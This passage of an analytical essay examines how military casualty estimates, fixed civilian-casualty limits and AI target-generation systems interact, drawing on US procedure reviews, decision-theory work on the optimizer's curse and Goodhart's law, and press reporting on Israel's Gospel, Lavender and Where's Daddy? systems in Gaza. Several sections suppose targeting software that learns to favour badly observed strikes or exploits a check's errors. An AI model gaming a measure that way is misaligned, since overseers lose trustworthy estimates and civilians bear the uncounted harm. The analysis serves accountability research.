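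Central Command's spokesman told Khan that Islamic State deliberately based itself among civilians and used them as shields, which made all this much harder. That is true and helps explain the errors, but it is also a reason to distrust an estimate of zero civilian casualties in a city that Islamic State held.

### Why the estimates don't improve

Congress ordered the assessment that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed more than 80 people, collected over 3,000 military documents and analysed a random sample of them. They studied how the military counts casualties after strikes and did not test the estimates made beforehand. Their findings help explain why nobody else has tested those estimates either.

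The main difficulty is that people in collapsed buildings can't be seen from the air. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in which investigators on the ground had found civilian casualties, and aerial video had missed them in 19. Military sources are fairly reliable for detecting a few people hit in the open or in a car, but much less so for people hit inside buildings, where strikes tend to kill far more.

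Officials were meant to accept a report if it was more likely true than not. In practice, when a strike had hit a building, they often wanted proof from the military's own footage. In March 2017 American forces bombed a school near Raqqa in Syria that they believed held 30 fighters. They rejected reports of civilian deaths because no video confirmed them, and reversed the decision only after Human Rights Watch supplied interviews with local people. For the whole battle of Raqqa, the coalition accepted responsibility for 240 civilians killed or wounded, while a group of organisations led by Amnesty International and Airwars put the figure between 774 and 1,600. According to Military Times (2022), RAND studied the battle separately and named poor intelligence as a major cause of civilian casualties, but did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law.

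Since 2019 American commanders have had to assess collateral damage after a strike, and analysts compare the result with the estimate. This comparison can fail to reveal errors if analysts use the same sort of video before and after the strike, because they can miss the same people both times. In January 2017 a planned strike in the Zerai district of Mosul had an estimate of zero. The footage taken afterwards lasted 82 seconds and showed no dead civilians, so the military dismissed the reports of deaths. The strike had killed 16 people, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge them until September 2020, so until then the estimate would have looked correct in official records.

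Bad counts can even make the estimates worse. Suppose staff predict two casualties for each of 100 strikes, or 200 in total. The strikes kill or injure 500 people, but video shows only 100 of them. An analyst comparing the records would conclude that the method exaggerates harm and would halve future estimates, when the right correction was to multiply them by 2.5. Commanders would then approve strikes that endanger more people, believing that the estimates had become more accurate.

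Counting casualties more accurately mostly means asking people on the ground. Across the 1,311 files Khan obtained, military investigators had visited the site of a strike once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. Hostile territory explains part of this, but journalists and aid groups reached many of the same places, at least later. The information the military did have was also hard to use. Michael McNerney told Army Times (2022) that his team called the data management "a hot mess", with spreadsheets scattered across shared drives and no central system for analysing them.

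Some counts improve with time. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, sent Congress updates to its civilian casualty reports for 2018 and 2023. Anyone who had calibrated the method against the 2018 figures would have used numbers the department was still revising eight years later.

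## Why does it matter who or what proposes the strikes?

Better casualty counts would improve the estimates, but staff would still estimate only the strikes that somebody had proposed. Two air forces could use the same worksheet, population tables and casualty limit, yet one could hurt several times as many civilians per strike because its planners submitted different proposals.

A simple model shows how this happens. A source proposes strikes, and a check passes or rejects each one. The source could be human planners, a decision-support system or both, and it is more likely to propose some strikes than others, such as those that are quick to find. The check stays the same throughout and passes any strike whose casualty estimate is at or below the limit. Real procedures leave officers more discretion, but ignoring that makes it easier to see the effect of the limit alone.

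The model works the same way for people and software. A tired planner with a quota to fill may choose much the same strikes as a program built for speed. But software can search far more options, and it applies its criterion to every one. A planner might drop a strike because there are children in the house, even if no rule requires it. A program gives weight to the children only if its designers included them in its objective, or if the examples it learned from happened to reflect that kind of restraint.

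Five effects follow, and each rests on assumptions that may fail in a real campaign.

### Casualties below the limit cost nothing

Suppose an air force wants to kill an enemy fighter. It can hit the fighter's car on a quiet road after six hours of surveillance, with 1 expected civilian casualty, or hit the fighter's home after ten minutes of surveillance, with 12 expected civilian casualties.

If the limit is 15, both candidates pass, and a system that scores candidates by speed will propose the home. If the limit is 5, only the road passes, so the same system will propose the road. The lower limit spares 11 people without any change to the software.

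The designers could also add a penalty for each expected casualty. If each one counted as 32 extra minutes of surveillance, the home would total 10 + (12 × 32) = 394 minutes and the road 360 + (1 × 32) = 392, so the system would choose the road even under a limit of 15. With a penalty of 31 minutes, it would choose the home. With a limit of 15 and no other instruction, the system gives no weight to casualties within the limit.

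Lowering the limit is a cruder tool. A third option, with 4 expected casualties after an hour of surveillance, would pass a limit of 5. The system would choose it over the road option, even though the road option has three fewer expected casualties.

Staying under the limit also saves the time needed to get higher approval. Dorsey quotes a 2024 ICRC report's warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will bring death and destruction to civilians "at greater speed and on a larger scale".

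All this assumes that nobody earlier in the process gives weight to civilian harm, and that the air force could have used the road. If the fighter never leaves home, a limit of 5 stops the strike or sends it to a more senior officer, and the attacker loses something. The example also assumes that the convenient option is the harmful one, which won't always be true. A truck parked alone in a desert is easy to find and to hit without hurting anyone else. In a city, though, people are easiest to find in places they return to, and other people tend to be there too.

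### Nobody compares the options

The law requires planners to choose the feasible method that harms civilians least. To apply that rule, somebody has to compare a strike on the road with a strike on the home, but the reviewer receives only the proposal to strike the home. Even a careful estimate of the casualties there won't show staff that the road was an option.

The American procedure shows the same pattern. It opens with yes-or-no questions about one target, such as whether it is a valid military target under the commander's guidance, but none about whether a different strike would serve the same purpose. Later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list four responses for a crew that can't use the recommended direction of attack. The crew can keep the same target and ignore the recommendation, change the weapon, or affect the target by other means, or it can abort.

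So an attacker has to compare the options at the stage where candidate strikes are generated, because carefully reviewing only one option doesn't satisfy a duty to compare them. Wolf makes a related argument that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, including the choice of the features that software uses to classify people. Otherwise, sloppy work at one stage could lawfully undo careful work at another. The same reasoning seems to cover the choice between the road and the home.

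An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends Israel's use of AI partly by arguing that the systems are used only in the intelligence-gathering phase. Staff later corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. These checks can catch some errors, such as a wrong name or address, when staff gather fresh evidence. They do much less to help staff compare a strike with its alternatives, because most alternatives drop out in the early phase.

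The problem shrinks if reviewers regularly ask what alternatives there were, but they depend on the planners or the software for the answer and need time to get it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of attacks planned with AI can make meaningful precautions "difficult or impossible".

### The check lets through the estimates that are too low

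Every estimate contains some error, and a strike is more likely to pass when the error makes it look safer than it is. How much this matters depends on which strikes the person or software proposes.

Suppose the limit is 10 casualties, and the true harm of the candidate strikes is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Each estimate equals the true harm plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4, so the estimates are right on average across all the candidates.

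1. The estimates vary more than the true harm because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(4² + 4²) = 5.66.
2. The limit is (20 − 10) / 5.66 = 1.77 standard deviations below the mean. About 3.9 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point, so about 1 candidate in 26 passes.
3. The average of that bottom 3.9 per cent lies 2.17 standard deviations below the mean. The strikes that pass therefore have an average estimate 12.3 below 20, or **7.7**.
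4. True harm accounts for half the variance of the estimates (16 out of 32), and error accounts for the rest. So the true harm of these strikes is on average only half as far below 20, which puts it at **13.9**.

The approved strikes hurt about 80 per cent more people than estimated, and about nine in ten of them exceed the limit. This happens even though nobody cheated and the estimating method is unbiased, because the strikes that passed the check were mostly those whose harm had been underestimated by chance.

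Now suppose planners look for less harmful strikes from the start, so that their candidates have a mean true harm of 6. Everything else stays the same. The limit is then 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, and 76 per cent of candidates pass. Those that pass have an average estimate of 3.7, which is 0.41 standard deviations below the mean, and an average true harm of 4.8.

The table adds a case in which staff spend less time watching each target, and the standard deviation of the error rises from 4 to 8.

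| Candidates | Share that passes | Average estimate of those that pass | Their average true harm | Share of them truly above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm 20, error 4 | 4% | 7.7 | 13.9 | 90% |
| Mean harm 6, error 4 | 76% | 3.7 | 4.8 | 7% |
| Mean harm 20, error 8 | 13% | 5.5 | 17.1 | 97% |

The last row is the most worrying. With poorer surveillance, more than three times as many candidates pass, and the approved strikes have lower estimated harm but do more actual harm. A unit that measures its success by approved strikes would therefore gain from watching its targets less. Software trained on past approvals could learn to favour badly observed targets without anyone intending it, because those targets passed more often.

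Decision theorists call a close relative of this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

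The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which were too low because of an error in the simulation.

A casualty limit is even closer to the situation in *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013), where people accept anything whose estimated value passes a threshold and systematically overvalue what they accept. Staff applying a casualty limit accept strikes with low estimates of harm, so they tend to underestimate the harm from the strikes they accept. If software also ranks targets by estimated military value, the ones at the top will tend to be worth less than estimated. A commander weighing proportionality could then receive too low an estimate of the harm and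 too high an estimate of the gain.

AI researchers usually discuss this under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a regulator who cannot observe the real goal and so permits whatever scores above a threshold on an imperfect measure. Choosing by the measure also selects for its errors. The same thing happens in the table's first row, again with the sign reversed.

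They also describe a situation in which an agent with different goals chooses first. The agent knows which measure the regulator will use and picks cases in which the measure's errors serve its own ends. In targeting, the regulator would be the military's check and the agent would be whatever proposes the strikes. The program that learned to favour badly observed targets would fit this description, though it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

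In principle, the basic form is easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat and recommends Bayes' rule, which here means pulling each estimate towards the average for its source. With the numbers above, staff would move every estimate halfway to that average. To keep expected true harm at or below 10, they would have to reject any strike from the first source with a raw estimate above 0, but could accept strikes from the second with raw estimates up to 14. The right threshold therefore depends on the source, and to set it staff need to know each source's average harm and the size of its errors. These figures may not exist, since nobody has publicly calibrated the American estimates.

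The normal model is a simplification. It assigns a negative number of casualties to about 7 per cent of the candidates in the second source, and it treats the errors as equally large for every strike. In reality, many strikes hurt nobody and a few hurt dozens.

The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. Suppose planners propose striking 100 houses, of which 80 contain a family of six and 20 are empty. Surveillance misses a family one time in four, and a strike is approved only if its estimate is zero. The 20 empty houses pass, and so do 20 occupied ones, so half the approved strikes hit a family despite an estimate of zero. If planners had instead looked for empty houses first and proposed 80 empty and 20 occupied ones, 85 would have passed with the same surveillance, and 5 of those would have contained families.

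Occasional very large errors probably make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. When they are common enough, optimizing the measure harder can be useless or even damage the goal. At Hawija, where the model had predicted no deaths, as many as 70 people died. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, one that large would essentially never occur.

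### Nobody adds up the strikes

Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. The check helps limit the average harm but not the number of strikes.

Suppose an air force carries out 10 strikes a week with an average of 8 civilian casualties each, or 80 in total. It then adopts software that finds ten times as many targets and halves the average harm per strike. It now carries out 100 strikes a week with an average of 4 civilian casualties each, or 400 in total. Someone reviewing individual strikes would see an improvement, even though weekly civilian casualties have risen fivefold.

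This isn't necessarily wrong. If each strike is worth the harm it does, a hundred strikes may be worth a hundred times the harm, and they might end the war sooner. The same holds for the fighter on the road. Six hours of surveillance allows either one road strike, with 1 expected casualty, or 36 home strikes, with 432 expected casualties, but the home strikes also hit 36 fighters instead of one.

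The argument gets weaker as the list of targets grows. An attacker with a short list will probably put the most important targets on it, while a system that can produce hundreds of names will include much less important ones. The gain per strike then falls while the limit stays the same. A proportionality review could still catch this if the reviewer has a realistic idea of what the hundredth target is worth and enough time to consider it.

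Strikes also affect one another, and estimating each one separately can miss this. People who lose their homes move in with relatives or into empty buildings, so after a few weeks of heavy bombing the population tables may be badly out of date. Ten strikes in one night could have quite different results from ten spread over a year, even if the worksheets were the same.

The volume effect assumes that the extra strikes would not have happened otherwise. Where aircraft or bombs are scarce, more candidate targets may only lengthen the queue. That can still change the outcome, for better or worse, because the air force has more targets to choose from.

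### Harm that the worksheet omits can grow unseen

Misidentification is the most important harm here that the casualty estimate leaves out. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), by the American nonprofit research organisation CNA, sorts civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification. CDE is meant to predict only the collateral damage.

Suppose staff who watch each target for hours misidentify 2 in 100, staff using a quicker process misidentify 10 in 100, and each mistake kills five people whom the worksheet doesn't count. The slower process would cause 10 uncounted deaths in a hundred strikes, and the quicker one would cause 500 in a thousand. The casualty estimate for each strike could be the same under both processes.

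Software can also raise the share of mistakes by searching a wider population, even if it is no less accurate. Suppose a program correctly flags 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. If analysts use it on 1,000 people already under suspicion, half of whom are fighters, it flags 450 fighters and 5 civilians, so about 1 per cent of those flagged are civilians. If they use it on a city of 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters, it flags 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so 35 per cent of those flagged are civilians.

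Wolf argues that the first precaution with such a system is to measure how often it wrongly flags civilians, because without that rate nobody can judge whether a further precaution is worth the military disadvantage. Halving the errors saves many people if 2 in 10 flagged targets are wrong and far fewer if 1 in 100 are. Wolf adds that a commander who demands a closer match before calling someone a target will miss more real fighters, so a military that wants a longer list has a reason to accept a looser match.

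Preferring strikes with low casualty estimates can even favour these mistakes. Suppose a civilian lives alone in a detached house and the software wrongly flags them as a fighter. They are easy to find, and the casualty estimate is zero because nobody else is nearby. A system that ranked targets by speed and low estimated harm would put this strike near the top.

This effect grows only if the uncounted harm rises with the number of strikes or the speed of the process. Good software could instead reduce that harm, for example by identifying people more reliably than hurried analysts do.

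### When a wider search reduces harm

Software can also find better options because it searches more widely. A planner with an hour may think of two ways to hit a target, while a program might compare a hundred combinations of place, time and weapon. Some of those will probably be much safer for civilians than either of the planner's ideas, and the program can pick them out if its objective penalizes civilian harm.

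The earlier model can show how large the benefit is. Suppose the options for hitting one target have a mean true harm of 20, and that true harm and the error in estimating it each have a standard deviation of 4. One system picks the option with the lowest casualty estimate. Another picks the most convenient option, and convenience has a correlation of 0.5 with true harm. The limit is high enough that it rules out none of the options.

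| Options searched | Lowest estimate found | True harm of that option | True harm of the most convenient option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 23.1 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 12.9 | 25.0 |

The optimizer's curse still applies. After a search of 100 options, the chosen strike has an estimated harm of 5.8 but a true harm of 12.9. That is well below 20, so a commander who expected the true harm to exceed the estimate would still want the wide search. When the system looks for convenient strikes instead, searching more options makes the result worse. The last column would stay at 20 if convenience and harm were unrelated, and it would fall if convenient strikes tended to be safer.

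More searching helps when the objective gives enough weight to harm and the estimates help identify the safer options. The effect also depends on what the system is searching for. The table compares ways of hitting one target, and the air force uses only one of them. If the system is searching for more targets, the air force may strike every one that passes, and total harm can rise even if each strike is well chosen. If most of the harm comes from something the estimate omits, choosing an option with a lower estimate does little to reduce it.

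There is some evidence that considering civilians earlier, when operations are planned, reduces harm to them. According to CNA, the international force in Afghanistan began to consider risks to civilians more effectively in its planning from 2009, so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. For example, staff used surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* concludes from operational data that the United States has reduced civilian harm and become more effective at the same time when it built protection into all aspects of planning and kept learning from its operations. The short paper doesn't give the figures behind this conclusion, and both conditions are hard to meet.

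The same paper identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm from more than 2,000 incidents, and CNA judges that AI could at least partly mitigate all 12. Software could warn a crew that someone has walked into the target area, or that the scene no longer matches the image staff used for the casualty estimate. These are sensible responses to known failures, but they are proposals rather than test results. Most of the incidents also involved poor knowledge of civilians in the area, because military intelligence concentrates on the enemy. A search for safer strikes would have to rely on the same poor information.

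Some tools already use civilian data earlier in the process. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that searches the area around a proposed target for places of concern. Arnav Jagasia, an engineer at the company that makes it, says the software always uses the global list of protected sites, and that commanders can add other data and run several such checks during the targeting process. This could steer planners away from a bad candidate before they put much work into it. But a warning doesn't itself count against a target, so planners can note that there is a school nearby, confirm that the estimate is within the limit, and carry on.

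### How to tell which case is real

The check may not distinguish the two kinds of system, because both propose strikes that pass it, but changing the limit would reveal the difference.

Suppose commanders raise the limit from 5 to 15 and change nothing else. A system that gives enough weight to harm will keep proposing to hit the fighter on the road, and the average estimate for such targets will stay near 1. A system that considers only speed will switch to the home, and the average will rise towards 12. The comparison should include only targets that forces could already strike under the old limit, because a higher limit also allows strikes on targets that have no safer option, and those would raise the average even if the system gave enough weight to harm.

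Another test is possible when a military adopts a faster system but keeps the same limit. If the system is designed to minimise harm along with its other goals, true civilian harm per target should fall as it searches more options for each one. If harm per target rises, or total harm rises much faster than the military results, the system is probably optimising for something else.

Both tests are hard to run on a real war. Commanders tend to loosen limits and speed up targeting at the same time, often because the fighting has intensified, and heavier fighting would raise casualties anyway. The most direct evidence would be a log of the options that the system or the planners considered and did not submit, with a casualty estimate for each. If the log listed 1 expected casualty for the road and 12 for the home, and the planners had submitted the home, investigators could see that they had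 passed over the less harmful option without using a statistical model. Investigators would also need counts from the ground, because harm that the estimates omit could rise while every figure in the log stayed the same.

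## What happened to the tradeoff in Gaza?

In October 2023 the Israeli military raised its casualty limit in a single afternoon. A sudden change like this is close to the test that would show whether a targeting process gives weight to civilian harm. But within a few weeks the military had also widened its list of targets, stopped giving most warnings and come to rely more on software, so it is hard to tell what effect any one change had.

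The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. By the end of 2024, the health authorities in Gaza had counted more than 45,000 Palestinian dead, according to The Forward. The authorities do not separate civilians from fighters in their count.

Most of what outsiders know about the targeting process comes from two groups of journalists. The New York Times report *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published the other two reports. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November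 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) on six intelligence officers who served in the war. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

### Twenty civilians per strike

Kingsley reports that the Israeli military sorts strikes into four levels of risk. Level Zero forbids putting any civilian at risk, and the other three allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. American estimates also count the injured, so an Israeli limit of 20 permits more harm than an American limit of 20 would.

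| When | The rule, as Kingsley reports it |
|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian harm. Sometimes they could risk up to 5 civilians, and rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October, 10.50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The daily cap ends |
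| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

The order of 7 October also let officers pursue the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts, small ammunition stocks and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Many of these targets had never been a priority. The military therefore began accepting more deaths per strike just as its targets became less valuable, although proportionality allows fewer deaths for a less valuable target.

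One source told +972 Magazine that each target has a file that includes the number of civilians likely to die. When the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may act on every file marked 5 or below. Raising the limit to 20 therefore lets them also act on every file marked 6 to 20. Another official recalled that in earlier operations, superiors did not always approve a strike on a house marked 5, and wanted a senior commander to be living there. In those operations, expected civilian deaths still counted against a strike even when they were within the limit. If the sources are right about 2023, such deaths no longer counted when the target was a junior fighter, which is the first of the five selection effects described earlier.

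The accounts differ on the number. Two sources in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) put the early limit for low-ranking militants at 15 or 20, and one said it "went up and down" and was once as low as five. The order of 7 October may have set a maximum, with directives sometimes setting lower limits.

The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed. A senior officer said its leaders believed Israel faced an existential threat. In its official statement, the military cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its fighters' practice of hiding among civilians. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also told the Guardian that staff assess the expected gain and harm of each strike individually, not by category. But one of Abraham's sources, an officer called A., said that "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice.

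Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that nobody can set a tolerable number of civilian deaths for a whole class of targets, which is much the same objection Dorsey makes to fixed benchmarks. A limit is lawful only if somebody still weighs each strike that falls below it, and A. and the IDF disagree about whether anybody did.

The daily cap lasted only two days, but it was the only reported rule that limited the total number of civilians endangered across strikes. Israel hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, by its military spokesman's count, or about 537 a day. At that pace, a cap of 500 would have allowed an average of less than one endangered civilian per target. A cap that tight also gives commanders a reason to avoid endangering civilians even when a strike is within the per-strike limit. A strike that endangers 20 people uses 4 per cent of the day's allowance,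 which commanders might want to save for a more important target.

Israeli officials described the cap as a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the American military academy at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. Although the cap would restrain officers who wanted more strikes than it allowed, it could encourage those who thought their superiors expected them to use it up. After 10 October, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal, and no reported rule limited the total.

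### Running out of targets

In earlier Gaza wars, officers worked through a "target bank", a database of hundreds of people and places that analysts had researched in advance. In 2023 the air force used up much of it within days, according to 11 officers and officials who spoke to Kingsley and his colleagues. Five officers said the military then encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. A member of the military's target-production unit told +972 Magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

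In the 2014 war Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days. Sources who served then said that a rate of 100 to 200 a day had left the air force with nothing of military value to hit. In 2023 Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Three software systems reportedly helped supply them:

- **The Gospel** recommends buildings. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in 2021 the system produced 100 targets in a day, whereas staff had at times produced 50 in a year. The military says it also reduces civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call it unproven at best.
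- **Lavender** scores people by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
- **Where's Daddy?** tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them arrives at a particular place, often the family home.

These tools made it easy to enlarge the campaign. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Each resulting strike could pass its own check, and no senior commander had to decide whether adding 1,200 targets was worth the combined harm.

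Lavender's developers gave it data on known militants, and it identified characteristics they shared. It then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a lecture by a senior Israeli intelligence officer about a system that the organization believes is Lavender or a closely related program. The method he described is called positive unlabelled learning. Developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, so the program gets no confirmed examples of civilians.

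About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly.

The true number may well have been higher. A senior officer called B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that looser definitions included police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold generally admits weaker matches, so the original sample's result need not hold for the longest list. The Guardian notes that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, although Lavender also covered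 Islamic Jihad.

The war may have made the scores less reliable. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit that built Lavender suggests looking for people who often change phones or addresses. If Lavender used those signs, the war would have made militants harder to tell from everyone else, because it had displaced 1.7 million people by late November.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. He said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant's phone that had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking for a male voice would rarely catch those mistakes. The casualty estimate doesn't count a civilian whom staff mistake for the target, so pressure for more names can increase this harm without the increase showing up in the estimate, which is another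 of the five effects.

The IDF denies most of this. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and requires analysts to verify each target independently. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which an IDF officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The claim about verification may be true of some units. Kingsley found that some officers confirmed a target only after overhearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

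### Homes were easier to hit

A. told Abraham that "it's much easier to bomb a family's home" and that the system was designed to look for militants there. Software could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, and a phone signal could show when the person was home. Following a fighter until he was alone would have taken much more surveillance. According to the sources, the military struck people at home as a first option, usually at night and usually in houses where no military activity took place.

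This closely matches the earlier example of a fighter whom an air force could hit at home or on a quiet road. Strikes away from home were sometimes a real option. Kingsley reports that before the war, the military could target rank-and-file militants only when they were alone outside. As in that example, none of the accounts describes a reviewer who saw and compared both options for the same man.

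For other targets, a safer option may not have existed. Many militants used tunnels, so an aircraft may have been able to reach some of them only at home. Precautions could also let a target escape. In 2014 the military attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, after phoning neighbours and dropping a small warning projectile on the roof. Everybody escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, without warning, a guided one-ton bomb hit the house where he was visiting his siblings and killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The military did gain something from this attack, so the legal question is whether the deaths were excessive relative to that gain.

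Convenience also influenced the choice of bomb. An officer called C. told Abraham that "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". The army therefore dropped unguided bombs on junior militants in low buildings, bringing down the whole house. Junior militants in tower blocks were usually safe, because killing them would have taken a more precise and expensive weapon. On this account, the army used its least precise weapons on the least important targets, which again is the opposite of what proportionality suggests.

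The IDF says that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, that aircraft can drop unguided bombs precisely, and that "the clear majority" of its munitions were guided. Abraham cites American intelligence estimates, reported by CNN, that about 45 per cent were unguided. Both can be roughly right, but neither gives a separate figure for strikes on junior militants. The IDF also denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

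One recollection comes close to a test of what the limit did. B. told Abraham that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because a whole family at home put the house over the limit. The limit then went up again. The lower limit would have made less difference if officers had already been choosing the least harmful option for each target, and B. doesn't describe looking for other places to strike the same men. This is one officer's memory, without figures, but it suggests that the lower limit spared those families while it lasted.

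### Counting people by their phones

An officer about to strike a house needed to know how many civilians were inside. According to Kingsley, the most careful method was to hack the target's phone and listen to the people around him. Officers could also try to trace the phones of the building's other known residents, but this could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time for such work, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant. Seventeen described a simpler model that officers routinely used instead.

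The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each from signals to mobile phone towers, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, and worked out what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood:

**expected civilians = prewar residents of the building × share of the neighbourhood's residents still there**

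If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held ten people would count as holding five, and one that normally held five would count as holding 2.5.

The model also spreads the remaining residents evenly across houses, which is a worse problem than imprecision because frightened people gather together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbourhood has 100 houses with 10 residents each, and 80 per cent of the people leave. The model correctly estimates that 200 people remain and assigns two to each house. But if those 200 have gathered in 10 houses, each of those houses holds 20 people and the other 90 are empty.

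The average estimate across all 100 houses is exactly right, so the errors would cancel out if the air force picked houses at random. But it picks a house because a tracking system shows that somebody is at home, so it always picks one of the crowded ones. Each strike endangers 19 people besides the target, while the estimate is two at most. A lower limit would not help much, since an estimate of two is still under a limit of five.

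Strikes with underestimated harm are the most likely to pass, and the method of finding targets in Gaza makes this effect much stronger. Three officers told Kingsley's team that the model ignored how people cluster in wartime.

On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. It said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. Most of the neighbourhood had since left, so the formula would have suggested that only a few people remained. Two surviving brothers told the Times that relatives had moved in, bringing the number of people in the house to 52, and that at least 42 died.

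Phone networks had also failed across Gaza several hours before that strike, so a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody there. Dead batteries and power cuts had the same effect on the model, since a person whose phone is off looks like a person who has left. Human Rights Watch found data on the same 620 blocks, which the military had apparently published online by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them.

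Even an accurate estimate could go out of date. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. One of Abraham's sources said that officers located a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families with children were in the building.

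Starting in November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong assessments, according to two American officials. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments.

The military could not easily correct the model from experience, because it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. Abraham's sources said that when the target was a junior militant, the military had stopped doing its usual post-strike check to save time, and often did not know whether the target had died. The military did not answer the Times's questions about the model. It told the Guardian that it uses a variety of methods to make its assessments as accurate as possible in the circumstances.

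### How much was the software to blame?

Figures that +972 Magazine collected allow a rough comparison with the 2014 war. By about 10 November 2023, Israel had struck 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets as in all of that war. Over roughly the same period, according to United Nations data, 312 families had lost ten or more members, nearly 16 times as many as the 20 in 2014. The number of such families per target had therefore risen about sixfold.

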